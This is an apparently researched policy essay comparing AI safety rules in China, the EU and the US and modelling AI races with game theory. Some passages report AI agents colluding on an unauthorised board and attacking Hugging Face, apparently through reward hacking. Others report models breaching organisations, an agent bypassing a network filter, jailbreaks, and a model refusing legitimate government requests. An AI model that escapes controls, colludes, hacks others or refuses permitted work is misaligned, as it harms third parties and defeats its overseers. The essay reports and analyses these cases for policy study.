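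Refusals almost never stop a user who gives a convincing false reason for a request. In these cases the companies had to identify the user from other signs, which was possible only because the model ran on their own computers. Their reports are good evidence that safeguards on hosted models catch some state users, but they can't show how many go unnoticed.

In November 2026 North Korea also boasted of an AI-enabled torpedo system, Hürriyet Daily News reports. North Korea often exaggerates about its weapons, so the claim is weak evidence that the torpedo works, and it doesn't indicate whose AI model the torpedo might use.

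China could become the more important supplier for many of these states. In July 2026, 29 countries became founding members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a Shanghai-based body meant to help developing countries get access to AI. Cheung and Wang quote a Chinese law professor, Zhang Huibin, who thinks countries given capable open-weight models will "naturally accept" the technical standards and rules that come with them.

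He is probably too optimistic about the models themselves. An importing state can fine-tune away a Chinese model's refusals as easily as an American model's. Chinese political training may also not carry over to other languages, since Kimi K2 Thinking repeated the party's views much less often in English than in Chinese. Technical standards may last longer, because a ministry that has built its software around one family of models will find it expensive to switch.

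Some Chinese scholars want a stricter system. Under the tiered scheme that Cheung and Wang describe, developers could release basic models freely, frontier models would need a security review, and the most sensitive ones would stay in China. Keeping those models in China would keep the strongest attack tools away from Iran and North Korea more reliably than any licence condition, but the Chinese army and police could still use them.

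## Do democratic governments hold developers to their safety measures?

Democracies hold developers to some of their safety measures, but less firmly than the contrast with China suggests. The European Union can fine a company that neglects the dangers of its most capable models, and California can fine one that breaks its own published safety plan. The US federal government has no comparable law and relies mostly on companies' promises. Most of these rules don't cover armed forces, and in 2026 the US Defense Department blacklisted a developer that insisted on two limits to military use of its model.

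### What binds a developer

The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024. Developers of general-purpose models have had duties under it since August 2025, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine those that ignore them. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes when training takes more than 10^25 calculations. Their developers must test them (including with deliberate attacks), reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

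Companies can show that they comply by following a code of practice, which names four kinds of systemic risk: chemical, biological and similar weapons; hacking; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. DeepSeek's policy on releasing weights covers much the same areas, but Europe's rules carry penalties. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can order it to withdraw a model. The Commission has had these powers for only a few months, so it is too early to know how readily it will use them.

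California's law on frontier AI took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 calculations, and most of its duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state. The framework must cover models the company uses only internally, which China's rules for public chatbots don't cover.

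But the company writes the framework itself and can weaken it later, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law therefore holds a company to its current promises but doesn't set how much it must promise. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which a company with annual sales of $20 billion takes in in under half an hour. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has similar duties and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeated violations.

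The US federal government has a voluntary agreement with developers instead of a law. On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Each company promised to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, work with an outside evaluator, and put a board committee in charge.

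According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord does not establish a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method, so a company can apparently choose its own of each. The signatories did accept that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). An executive order issued the same day binds federal agencies, but it requires them to use the term "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" where the law allows, and to propose a definition within 60 days.

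| Where | Who must act | What is checked | What happens on breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Developers of general-purpose models, with stricter duties above 10^25 calculations | Testing, risk reduction, security, incident reports | Fine of up to 3% of worldwide sales or €15 million; the Commission can order withdrawal |
| California | Developers above 10^26 calculations, mainly those with revenue over $500 million | Whether the company publishes and follows its own framework; incident reports | Up to $1 million per violation |
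| New York (from January 2027) | Large frontier developers | Published safety framework; incident reports | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
| US federal accord | Six companies that signed | Internal controls, outside evaluation, board oversight | No legal penalty |
| China | Providers of generative AI services to the public | Training data and answers, mostly for forbidden or offensive content | The regulator can keep the service off the market |

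Unlike California and New York, China can require a company to get a regulator's approval before it releases a model. But Chinese regulators use this power mainly to control content, while the European and American texts are mostly about misuse and loss of control.

Strong safeguards don't always depend on strict rules. American models resisted jailbreaks far better than DeepSeek's in CAISI's 2025 tests, although no federal law required it and California's law was not yet in force. The American companies presumably had other reasons, such as lawsuits, corporate customers and employees who care about safety. So a democracy can do well on the performance test and badly on the rule test, at least as long as those reasons outweigh the pressure to go faster.

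### China as an argument against rules

American opponents of regulation often argue that it would hand the lead to China. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Its supporters warned that without it the United States would lose an arms race (Abiri, *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, 2025). The Senate removed the moratorium that July by 99 votes to 1 (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026).

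Trump kept trying to limit state AI laws. In November 2025 he demanded a single federal standard and warned that China could otherwise "easily catch" the United States, according to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Claims Overregulation Will Allow China To Beat US* (2025). The next month he ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The same order made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money.

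Some states gave way to White House opposition. In Utah, a Republican legislator proposed a bill requiring large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. The White House wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that the bill was "unfixable". A House committee had approved it without dissent, but it died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

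Colorado rewrote its 2024 AI law in May 2026, after xAI and the Justice Department sued but before any court had ruled. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, said the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Connecticut's governor, however, signed a broad AI law even though the technology industry had asked him to veto it.

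Companies also object to state laws for a reason unrelated to China. Matt Schruers, head of a technology trade association, argues that conflicting state rules are expensive, especially for small firms. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports that Schruers wants one national standard, and that the other panellists, a state legislator and a privacy advocate, agreed that AI needs more oversight. The dispute is partly about who should write the rules. But replacing strict state rules with a weak federal one would spare companies the conflicting rules and leave everyone else worse off.

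Congress has moved away from a simple ban on state AI laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June House draft that would have overridden state laws for three years, and 203 state legislators signed a letter against it. In July, two of the draft's sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would at first have stopped states from adding their own duties on risk disclosure, audits and incident reporting. In November, one of those sponsors, Lori Trahan, published a plan that would keep more protective state laws.

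The Democrats won majorities in both chambers of Congress in the November 2026 elections. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) cite an exit poll in which over half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice, but they found it unclear what form any new AI policy would take. Still, unlike Chinese citizens, US voters had the chance to replace the legislators who write AI rules.

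Trump sounded a little more open to guardrails after the elections. In a television interview broadcast on 8 November, he said "I don't mind guardrails", but he did not want rules that would put the United States in "a deep second position" behind China (*Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails*, 2026). He also claimed that China has no guardrails (Financial Express, *'China has no guardrails'*). The interviewer, Ross Douthat, replied that Beijing has the guardrails of a totalitarian state, and Trump answered that whatever Xi says there is law (Lautier, *Trump veut bien des garde-fous pour l'IA*).

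Trump was wrong about public chatbots, which China regulates closely, but closer to the truth about weapons and loss of control, where China has few binding rules. The United States has few federal rules on those risks either, so the gap in China's rules is a poor reason to think that a modest federal law would put the United States far behind.

Eleven days later, at a summit in Shenzhen, Trump seemed to harden his position again. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* quotes him as opposing "any form of robust regulation", but Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) has "globalist" instead of "robust". The difference matters because a president can reject international control and still sign a domestic safety law.

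Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, has made the most systematic case against this way of thinking, which he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice". He argues that cutting rules to beat a rival makes sense only if the lead will last, rules slow developers down a lot, and reaching advanced AI faster makes the country safer. He rejects all three. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months, so any lead a country gains by dropping its rules may soon disappear. He cites research which found that environmental regulation usually had little effect on competitiveness and sometimes encouraged invention. He also argues that an unregulated industry makes weapons knowledge easier for everyone to get, including the country's enemies.

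The security claim is the most convincing of these, because a dangerous model can harm the country that built it. The claim about the lead looks weaker than it did in 2025. Scores on a shared test can converge because the test has become too easy, and CAISI estimates that the American lead is still about eight months.

How much a safety rule slows an AI developer depends on what it requires. A developer with an eight-month lead could lose over a third of it if a law imposed a three-month wait before each release. But California requires a published plan and incident reports, which a company can prepare while it trains the model. A rule like that probably causes almost no delay, so the claim that it would let China win needs an explanation.

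A scholar of international relations goes further in Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump Frames Unregulated AI as a Way to Keep Ahead of China* (2026) and argues that slowing American AI would also slow Chinese AI. This is plausible where Chinese developers distil American models, but less so for research they do themselves. Officials in Washington have not been persuaded. They remained wary of undercutting the American lead even after American models had escaped test environments and hacked other companies, according to The Straits Times' *Trump brushes off AI doomsaying to guard US lead over China*.

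### Promises, break-ins and pauses

A safeguard that no law requires lasts only as long as the company wants to keep it. Anthropic had promised to pause development if its safeguards became inadequate for its models, but it dropped this promise in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

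A reasonable argument for the change is that if the most careful developer stops alone, the others will carry on, and the most capable models will then come from companies that care less about safety. But the new policy allows Anthropic to continue when its rivals are close behind, which is when a developer is most tempted to skip safety work and when the old promise would have mattered most.

The accidents came soon afterwards. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, investigated the July attack on Hugging Face in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI had about 1,200 agents in a hacking test and was supposed to have isolated them from each other. The agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to understand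 how the test would be scored, which is consistent with reward hacking.

Anthropic then disclosed that its own models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April. One model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Hürriyet Daily News reports that OpenAI's agents also hacked an Australian government portal, so the Hugging Face attack was one of several such incidents involving more than one company.

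California's law may not require a developer to report every accident like these. It covers loss of control that causes death or injury, but nobody is known to have been hurt in these accidents. It also covers models that deceive their developers to get around monitoring, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test meant to provoke it. A lawyer could argue that a break-in that harmed only another company's computers falls into neither category.

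OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had paused part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run of that type on hold until 28 August. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic said it had halted outside hacking tests and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks.

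OpenAI announced another, much wider pause in September after an agent in training bypassed a network filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) that the pause covered training, testing and any use with tools for the company's most capable models. The Associated Press connected the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites.

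These pauses cost the companies money and slowed them down during a race, so they are better evidence of good faith than any framework. But no published order from a regulator required them. The companies decided when to stop, what to stop and when it was safe to restart. They also had a commercial reason to act, because a customer will not give a company's agents access to its systems if those agents break into other people's. The companies might not have responded the same way to a danger that customers couldn't see.

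### The Pentagon and Claude's limits

The US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, began using Anthropic's Claude in March 2025 and signed a $200 million contract with the company that July. In September, the department insisted that Claude be available for "all lawful uses". According to Anthropic's court petition, described in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the company agreed to drop all its restrictions except those against mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

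Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued that current frontier models are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting* reports that he accepted that the military, not a private firm, must make operational decisions, but said Anthropic's two exceptions concerned broad areas of use. On 4 March 2026, with a war against Iran about to begin or just under way, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk. This label, which the government has traditionally used for firms tied to foreign adversaries, bars military contractors from using Anthropic's products in their work for the department.

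The department's case went beyond the two limits in the contract. According to PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), a conservative commentary, the court record describes Claude refusing some government requests that involved threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted messages about violence. Anthropic built a special version, Claude Gov, to handle more national security work. But the company and the department later disagreed about a sensitive overseas operation, and officials worried that Claude might fail when a commander needed it for a lawful task.

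It is reasonable to worry that a model will refuse legitimate requests. An analyst who asks for a summary of an intercepted threat should get one, and a model that refuses because the threat is violent is malfunctioning. But such refusals are a reason to train models better, not evidence that Anthropic was wrong to rule out autonomous weapons. A department that disliked the company's terms could have bought a different model without calling Anthropic a risk to national security.

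Hegseth had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes, so the company had to fight in two courts. In August 2026 Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, struck down the designation made under the narrower statute, which defines a supply chain risk as an adversary that may sabotage government systems. She found that the government wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic" for criticising it, as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

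The other case went to the federal appeals court in Washington, which ruled two to one for the department on 25 September. This statute also covers people who "manipulate" a technology, and the majority took the word to include training a model to refuse. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges had "no reason to doubt" the company's "noble intentions" but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as this kind of risk.

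The ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' military work, but it doesn't bar the rest of the federal government from using the model. On 13 October, Anthropic asked for a rehearing. On 18 November, the government urged the full court to refuse (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, Morse predicted that the court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

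If the ruling stands, it will discourage other companies from building in safeguards that might obstruct the army. A developer that wants military contracts now knows it can be blacklisted for an open, well-meant restriction. On the own-use test, the United States therefore looks more like China than one would hope, since both armies want models that do what officers ask. The EU's AI Act does not require safeguards in European military AI either, because it exempts systems that are exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

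The Pentagon can answer that an elected government should decide how its army fights, and that a private company has no mandate to overrule it. This argument is good where the law sets real limits. It is weaker for autonomous weapons, because governments have not agreed to negotiate a binding treaty on them, so "all lawful uses" may include nearly everything.

The American case is different because Anthropic could refuse in public, sue the government and win in one of two courts. A Chinese developer that refused the army's terms would be unlikely to publish its reasons, given what happened to the founders of Manus, so outsiders might never hear of the refusal.

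### The June suspension

In June 2026 the federal government showed that it can also stop a frontier model without any AI safety law. On 12 June the Commerce Department directed Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for foreign nationals, including those in the United States and those employed by Anthropic. The company switched both models off for all customers rather than try to separate them by nationality. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the order as the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

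The two models were the same underlying system, but Fable 5 was released to the public with safeguards, while Mythos 5 went to a smaller group with some of them lifted. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak that could get Fable 5 to find software flaws. It said the government had given it only "verbal evidence" of a narrow problem, and that this did not justify recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users, according to LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*. Two days earlier, Anthropic had itself asked for the government to have the power to block models with unacceptable risks. The Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, supported the order and said some things matter more than revenue.

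Anthropic's objection is hard to judge because the government did not publish its evidence. Mythos-class models could speed up serious cyberattacks, so acting quickly may have been right. But the order did not match the danger well, because an American criminal could have used the same jailbreak and would have kept his access. The model went offline for everyone only because Anthropic decided to switch it off.

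China's draft ban on exporting hacking tools has the same limitation. The EU's power to withdraw a model is at least based on duties that a developer can read in advance. Anthropic had no comparable standard to meet before the order, and other American developers still can't tell how serious a jailbreak has to be before the government orders them to cut off their users.

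## How does a rival's choice about safety change the race?

If China keeps safety measures that slow its developers down, American developers can be more cautious without losing the race. How much more cautious they can be depends on how hostile the rivals are, how much safety measures slow development, and whether each side can see what the other is doing. The effect can disappear if the leading company's closest competitor is another American company.

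### The race as a game

Most mathematical work on this question builds on the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016). *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) restates that model in a form that is easy to work through.

Two teams race to build advanced AI. Each team has a capability c, which is how fast it would go without safety precautions. Each also chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the higher score wins. The winner's level of safety is the probability that the world avoids a disaster, which would hit both teams equally. If the winner chose 0.3, the chance of a disaster is 70%.

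A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins without a disaster, 1 − e if a rival wins without a disaster, and 0 if there is a disaster. The e stands for enmity. At e = 1, a team thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster, and at e = 0 it doesn't care who wins.

Suppose both teams know each other's capability and the leader is ahead by Δ (delta). The leader wants to be as safe as it can while still winning. If it chooses safety level s, the second team can overtake it only with a safety level below s − Δ. Overtaking is then worth a little less than s − Δ to the second team, while losing is worth (1 − e)s. The second team gains by overtaking if s − Δ is greater than (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s > Δ/e. So the leader can raise its safety to Δ/e without giving the second team a reason to lower its own safety and overtake. If Δ/e is 1 or more, the leader can be completely safe.

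With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. If each team minds losing less, so that enmity falls to 0.5, safety rises to 0.6 and the chance of disaster drops to 40%, even though the teams' capabilities have not changed.

The risk of disaster also rises with the number of teams. If capabilities vary at random between 0 and some maximum μ that is no greater than e, the average risk with n teams is 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)). With μ and e both equal to 1, the risk is 67% for two teams and 83% for five. Armstrong and his co-authors also found that the overall risk can rise when teams know more about their positions in the race. Openness alone may therefore not calm rivals, though this finding concerns knowledge of capabilities, not of safeguards.

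Bova and colleagues use the model to study a promise to share the prize. If each team commits half of any winnings to causes that both teams value as highly as winning, the effective enmity halves. In the example with e = 1, this doubles the leader's safety from 0.3 to 0.6. They had companies in mind and admit that a winner might become powerful enough to obstruct the courts and keep the money. A state that won such a race would be even harder to hold to its promise.

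### A rival that keeps its safeguards

In the published model, both teams choose their safety out of self-interest. A government could instead fix the safety of its own developers by law. The following calculation, which is not in the published model, fixes the rival's safety at r, whatever the leader does. It assumes that the leader knows r, that safety slows both teams equally, and that a tie goes to the leader. The highest safety at which the leader still wins is then Δ + r or 1, whichever is smaller.

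If the rival has no safeguards (r = 0), a leader with the same lead of 0.3 can adopt a safety level of up to 0.3 without falling behind. Dario Amodei seems to have this case in mind when he says that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead. If the rival's safety level is 0.5, the leader can raise its own to 0.8, and the chance of disaster falls from 70% to 20%.

But a rival may be tempted to break such a rule. If it keeps its safety at 0.5, it loses and gets 0.8(1 − e). If it drops just below 0.5, it wins and gets almost 0.5, which is better whenever e is above 0.375. The rule therefore works between bitter rivals only if they keep to it even when breaking it would win the race. A state that requires safeguards of its companies but exempts its own laboratories would probably break the rule in that situation.

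The leader also has to decide whether the rule is real. If it trusts a rival that secretly has no safeguards, it chooses a safety of 0.8, the rival passes it with a safety of 0, and disaster is certain. If it distrusts the rival, it chooses 0.3 and wins, with a 70% chance of disaster. Trust gives the better odds if the leader thinks the safeguards are more than 37.5% likely to be real (because 0.375 × 0.8 = 0.3). This threshold is lower than one might expect because racing against a distrusted rival is already so dangerous. The leader still needs some way to check the safeguards, which is a separate problem.

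A leader's distrust may also push its rival to race. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence" and want the United States to avoid provoking it into doing so. In the model's terms, a leader that publicly assumes r = 0 gives the rival little reason to choose anything higher.

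OpenAI's closest competitors are probably Anthropic and Google, not Moonshot or DeepSeek. Extending the same variation to three teams shows why this matters. Suppose an American front runner leads another American company by 0.1 and a Chinese one by 0.3, and has to stay ahead of both.

| Safety of the American rival | Safety of the Chinese rival | Safety the front runner can afford |
|---|---|---|
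| 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

If only the Chinese company adopts safeguards, the front runner can be no safer than before, because it still has to stay ahead of the American rival. If the American rival already has safeguards, Chinese safeguards double the amount of safety the front runner can adopt without losing its lead. A rule binding all American developers would therefore help by itself and also make Chinese safeguards more valuable to the United States.

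*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a compatible result for companies that divide their resources between speed and safety. When a fixed pool of resources is split among more companies, more of it goes to speed, and a catastrophe becomes more likely if AGI arrives. The paper also finds that in a large enough market, companies race even though reaching AGI would, on average, leave them worse off.

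### When to copy a rival and when to ignore it

When a rival takes safety precautions, a country can take them too with less risk of losing the race, but it may instead take advantage of the rival's caution to win more easily. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a study from the American research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) work out when this happens.

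In one model, two countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that puts less effort into reducing risk. The first to reach AGI gets a payoff A and the other gets a smaller payoff B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance of being first falls to x, which is less than one half. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the added danger.

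If its rival is careful, a country that accelerates raises its chance of being first from one half to 1 − x. The better chance is worth (0.5 − x)(A − B), but accelerating also brings a loss of c. If the rival is already accelerating, both countries lose c anyway, so accelerating improves the country's chance of winning without adding to its loss.

If A = 10, B = 4 and x = 0.3, the gain is 1.2. When c is 1, each country accelerates whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither did. This is the prisoner's dilemma of the title, and one country's caution doesn't change the other's choice. When c is 2, the race is a coordination game, in which each country does best by copying the other. Whether Chinese caution would lead to American caution therefore depends on whether American leaders think the danger outweighs the advantage of being first.

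The model by Abraham and colleagues makes caution look more futile than it probably is, because both countries suffer the full damage, c, even if the careful one wins. It seems more natural to count the damage only if the winner accelerated. With that change (which is also not in the published model) and the same numbers, a country always accelerates if c is below about 1.7 and copies its rival if c is between 1.7 and 4. Above 4, it does best to be careful even against a careless rival, because it still has a 30% chance of winning and preventing the damage.

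*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the people who worry most about a rival's superintelligence should also most want to cooperate. It assumes, as arguments for racing usually do, that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states care above all about survival. From these assumptions it concludes that a race would be extremely dangerous, because it could lead to a war between great powers, a loss of control or the undermining of liberal democracy. The paper calls this a trust dilemma, in which cooperation is best for both sides but each has to believe that the other will cooperate. This corresponds to the coordination game with a high c.

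A newer RAND model, in Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), has more pessimistic results. It starts with a prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China would grow fastest by cooperating but end up sabotaging each other. Adding new weapons, repeated rounds or the possibility of a pre-emptive strike makes the rivalry worse. Cooperation to limit the technology's spread becomes possible only when Root adds dangers that build up over time and threaten both countries.

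Repetition can help caution last in the model by Abraham and colleagues, so the two RAND papers differ on this point. One possible reason is that countries in Root's model can attack each other's progress, which gives each more to fear from a long contest. In the Abraham model, countries also earn something in every round before AGI arrives, so caution can last if careful development earns more in the meantime than a sudden acceleration would.

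The necessary difference is small while AGI is far off. With the numbers above and c = 1, careful development has to earn only 0.02 more per round if each round has a 10% chance of AGI, but 0.2 more if the chance is 50%. An agreement that holds comfortably today could therefore fail as both sides begin to think AGI is close.

### Short races and frustrated runners-up

Time also matters in *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), which simulates a population of developers who tend to copy whichever strategy is most successful. Some always develop safely, some never do, and some start safely and then copy their rival's last move. Unsafe developers work v times as fast but have a probability p of a setback.

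When the prize is close, everyone is better off developing safely if p is greater than 1 − 1/v. Otherwise, the extra speed is worth more than the risk. But safe development spreads by itself only if p is greater than 1 − 1/(3v). This threshold is higher because an unsafe developer competing with a safe one takes the whole prize instead of half.

If unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast, the thresholds are 33% and 78%. Between them, developers end up working unsafely, although they would all do better if they all worked safely, so regulation helps. Above 78%, they work safely even without regulation. Han and colleagues conclude that below 33%, safety rules could do harm by preventing useful risk-taking. That conclusion counts only the developers' payoffs and leaves out harm to anyone else, such as a person in a third country whose hospital loses power, so it is a poor reason to deregulate frontier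 AI.

When the prize is far away, the income from each round matters more, and safe developers and those who copy their rivals do much better. This gives some weight to Graylin's impression that Chinese laboratories treat AGI as one long-term goal among several. A government that expects a long race has less reason to cut corners, though it could quickly change its mind if it began to think the finish was near.

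Han later worked with Cimpeanu, Santos and others on *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), which simulated developers with unequal numbers of competitors. They found that unsafe development became less common under almost all conditions when a few developers had many more competitors than the rest. They suggest that regulating these few influential developers could change how the others behave. Their simulated populations had 100 to about 1,000 developers, so the result may apply to the AI industry as a whole but is weak evidence about a race between two governments.

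In the formula by Armstrong and his co-authors, a longer lead always makes the winner safer. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) disagree in a preliminary paper, *Safety Not Guaranteed*. In their model, two states gain technical knowledge over time and decide in each period whether to deploy a technology or wait until they understand it better. A more capable version is more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states.

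If the state behind is very weak or only moderately hostile, it waits, and the risk rises when it catches up. If it is hostile and fairly capable, it gambles on an unsafe version, and the risk falls when it catches up. Stafford and colleagues compare this to a running race. Runners far behind give up, and those level with the leader may not risk being caught cheating, but someone slightly behind may see a short cut as the only way to win. China is capable and some months behind, so if its leaders came to see AI as a decisive race, it would be in the most dangerous position.

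In the same model, states may respond to a safer technology by deploying riskier versions of it, which can cancel the benefit or even increase the overall risk. Better safeguards are more likely to reduce risk between hostile states than between mild rivals, because hostile states would take large risks anyway. This holds only if both sides use the safeguards.

### What people do in experimental races

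Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in a simulated AI race, which a model alone cannot show. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, they recruited people online, paired them as competing companies and analysed the choices of 338 of them. In each round, both players chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and gave a larger immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds and nine on average. The player who got further won a prize but could also lose everything. The probability of this loss rose with the share of unsafe choices, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

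The data did not support the researchers' main preregistered hypotheses. Players who faced a maximum risk of 90% were not significantly more careful than those who faced 60%, and a separate test of willingness to gamble did not predict who would choose Unsafe.

The rival's last move was the best predictor of a player's next choice. When two players were level and one had just chosen Safe, the odds of that player switching to Unsafe were almost twice as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. This is consistent with carelessness spreading from one competitor to the next, and presumably caution spreads too.

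The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step behind was associated with about one-third higher odds of an unsafe choice in one analysis, a result that was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048). In another analysis, the increase was about a quarter and could easily be due to chance (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a safe rival, the estimates point the other way, with those in front more likely to choose Unsafe again. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their registered hypotheses had failed, and they say the results do not establish cause and effect.

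Setbacks in the experiment also affected only the player who took the risk, while an AI disaster could affect everyone. A more direct test would pair some players with a rival they could see always chose Safe, and check whether they relaxed or took advantage.

Role-playing games are less quantitative and include more of the politics. In Intelligence Rising, teams play governments and companies in the United States and China that are trying to develop extremely powerful AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) collects the impressions of three facilitators who ran 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024.

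Companies in these games often stressed safety to governments but gave it low priority internally. Races often split the players into national blocs, and the losing bloc then used military force to stop the winner from deploying its AI. Players who wanted cooperation usually needed a government to impose it, and deception weakened even agreements to slow down.

In the games, China was not usually reckless. The facilitators found it "generally more consistent and rational" than the United States in its efforts to reduce risk, partly because American elections kept disrupting long-term policy. This is evidence of what the players expected of China, not of how China would act. Of the 35 games played in person, 28 took place in Britain or the United States and none in China. The facilitators had also helped to design the game, and they had filled in a record for only 17 of the 43 sessions. Still,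 the finding is interesting because 39 of the games included players who worked in AI or were training to, and they did not simply assume that China would be careless.

### How much does safety slow a developer down?

All these models assume that safety slows development. If it does so only slightly, a rival's choice hardly matters. In the model by Armstrong and his co-authors, the formula gives two bitter rivals (e = 1) an average disaster risk of 67% if full safety sets a team back by the whole gap between the weakest and strongest possible team. The risk falls to 23% if full safety sets a team back by a quarter of that gap.

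Chinese adoption of safeguards matters most when they take a long time to complete. Suppose American developers are one team with the lead of about eight months that CAISI estimates. If a full set of safeguards took six months, they could complete it without falling behind, whatever China did. If it took 16 months and Chinese developers adopted no safeguards, the Americans could complete only half before losing their lead. They could complete the full set if Chinese developers completed half.

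Some safeguards clearly take few resources, such as the safety plans that California requires and the data filtering that O'Brien and colleagues tested, though only on small models.

Other safeguards make a model less capable. Moonshot made Kimi K3.1 Pro worse at hacking by filtering its training data. Moonshot intended this, but it is a disadvantage for a company that sells to security professionals or to an army.

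Safety problems can also cause delays. OpenAI took nearly two months to replace its scrapped Astra update, a delay that would use up almost a quarter of an eight-month lead. Not all of that delay can be attributed to safety, though, because a model that goes beyond what its users authorise is a defective product that OpenAI would have had to repair anyway.

None of these figures covers what it would take to keep control of systems much more capable than today's. If developers don't know how to show that such a system is safe, the delay lasts until someone works out how, which could take longer than any lead lasts. The small burden of current safeguards is therefore weak evidence about the burden in the final stretch, where most of the danger lies in the models of the race.

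Some safeguards arguably also make a product more useful. A company is unlikely to let an AI agent read its email if outsiders can hijack the agent with a planted message, so a developer that fixes this can sell to more customers. In the repeated RAND game, careful development would then earn more in each round, which is the condition for developers to remain cautious.

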